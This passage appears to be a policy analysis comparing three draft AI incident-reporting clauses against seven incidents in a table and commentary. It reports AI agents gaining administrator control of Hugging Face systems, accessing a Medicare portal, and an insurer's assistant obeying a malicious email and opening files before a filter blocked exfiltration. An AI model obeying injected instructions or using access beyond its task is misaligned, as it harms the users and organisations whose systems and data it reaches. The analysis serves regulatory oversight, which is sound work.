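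A company can meet a 72-hour deadline because it can report an event without knowing the consequences. The report may turn out to be wrong, and only the regulator receives it. The legal protection covers the report but not the company's logs, so it is narrower than the protection in Moran's bill.

### Seven incidents under the three clauses

The table applies each clause to seven incidents, based on what the companies knew when they had to decide whether to report. In the last case, the insurer's assistant obeys the malicious email and opens the files, but a filter blocks every outgoing message and keeps a complete record.

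| Incident | Presumption clause | Harm-first clause | Listed-event clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa forms | No report, because nothing suggests the model opened nonpublic data | No report | Report |
| Hugging Face attack | Report | Probably a report, because of the harm to Hugging Face | Report |
| Medicare portal | Report, because OpenAI could not rebut the presumption alone | Probably no report | Report |
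| EchoLeak | No report, because nobody has shown that an attacker used the flaw | No report | No report |
| Salesloft Drift theft | Report | Report | No report, because thieves took the data and the AI tool did not act |
| Patient record pasted into a chatbot | Probably a report | Probably no report | No report, because a doctor disclosed the data |
| Blocked injection | No report, but an entry on the quarterly list | No report | Report |

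The clauses agree only on Hugging Face and EchoLeak. The presumption and listed-event clauses each require reports on four incidents, but only two incidents are on both lists. The harm-first clause requires two reports, and the presumption clause requires both of them too. These totals are weak evidence of how many reports each clause would produce in practice, because the seven incidents are not a representative sample.

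Whether the harm-first clause covers the Hugging Face incident depends on whether it counts harm to organizations. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes agents gaining administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems, after which the company rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced credentials. If the clause counted only harm to people, OpenAI could reasonably have decided that no report was due.

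Missing evidence affects the result only for the Medicare portal and the patient record. In the other five cases, the result depends mainly on whether the clause covers that type of event. But incidents become famous partly because somebody can show what happened, so this sample probably understates how often the burden of proof matters. In the insurer's original incident, without the filter or its records, the presumption and listed-event clauses would require a report, but the harm-first clause would not.

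### Where each clause fails

The presumption clause doesn't cover the visa form incident because it concerns data, and a model can cause trouble without taking any data. Extending the clause to every unauthorized act would still not have required a prompt report, because Anthropic could have used the State Department's records to show that harm was unlikely. The incident would then have appeared only on the quarterly list. A presumption lets companies avoid reporting harmless incidents, including those a regulator could learn from.

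The presumption clause is also slow. OpenAI had documented the Medicare access by August 12, so the 30-day deadline would have fallen no later than September 11. OpenAI voluntarily emailed Services Australia on September 10, and the clause might not have produced a report any sooner. The listed-event clause would have required one by August 15. A shorter deadline for the presumption clause would fix this, but companies would have less time to gather evidence for a rebuttal and would report more harmless incidents.

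In the patient record case, the presumption clause sends a report to a regulator, which can do little with one doctor's mistake. The clause doesn't require the clinic to notify the patient, but HIPAA still would. If the clause covered every mistake of this size, the regulator could receive tens of thousands of small reports a year, as OCR does. For most of them, an annual batch would be enough.

The harm-first clause is better at giving people useful warnings. It covers the Drift theft, in which thieves took data that could let them into other systems, and avoids reports about a visa form that nobody processed. But a regulator relying on it would not have learned from OpenAI about the Medicare access unless it had asked for the company's findings. The clause would probably also leave the patient unaware that his HIV diagnosis had reached a chatbot company.

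The listed-event clause doesn't cover the Drift incident, which involved data from hundreds of companies. Legislators could now add thefts that use an AI tool's credentials, but that item would have been much harder to think of before Drift. Adding cases where employees paste confidential data into chatbots would be a worse idea, since it could overwhelm the regulator with reports that are better handled under data breach laws.

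Item (a) on the list is probably too broad. It would cover an agent that signs up for a newsletter without being asked, because the agent has acted on someone else's computer system outside its assigned task. A developer that tests models on random web pages might find hundreds of such events, and a separate report on each within 72 hours would not be useful. The regulator could accept reports of minor events in monthly batches, as NHTSA does for less serious crashes, but someone would then have to decide which events are minor.

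The blocked injection is the hardest case. The insurer can prove that no data leaked, so its customers need no warning. Moran's near-miss provision would not require a report, because a safeguard worked and the incident posed no serious risk to national security or public safety. But another insurer might use the same assistant without a filter. The regulator would learn of the attack within three days under the listed-event clause, but might not learn of it for three months under the quarterly list. The faster report is justified if the attack is new and works on many companies' assistants, but the quarterly list is enough for an attack that has already been reported many times.

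None of the clauses covers EchoLeak, although it could have exposed data at many companies. Legislators who want regulators to hear about such flaws would have to add a separate duty for suppliers to report them confidentially.
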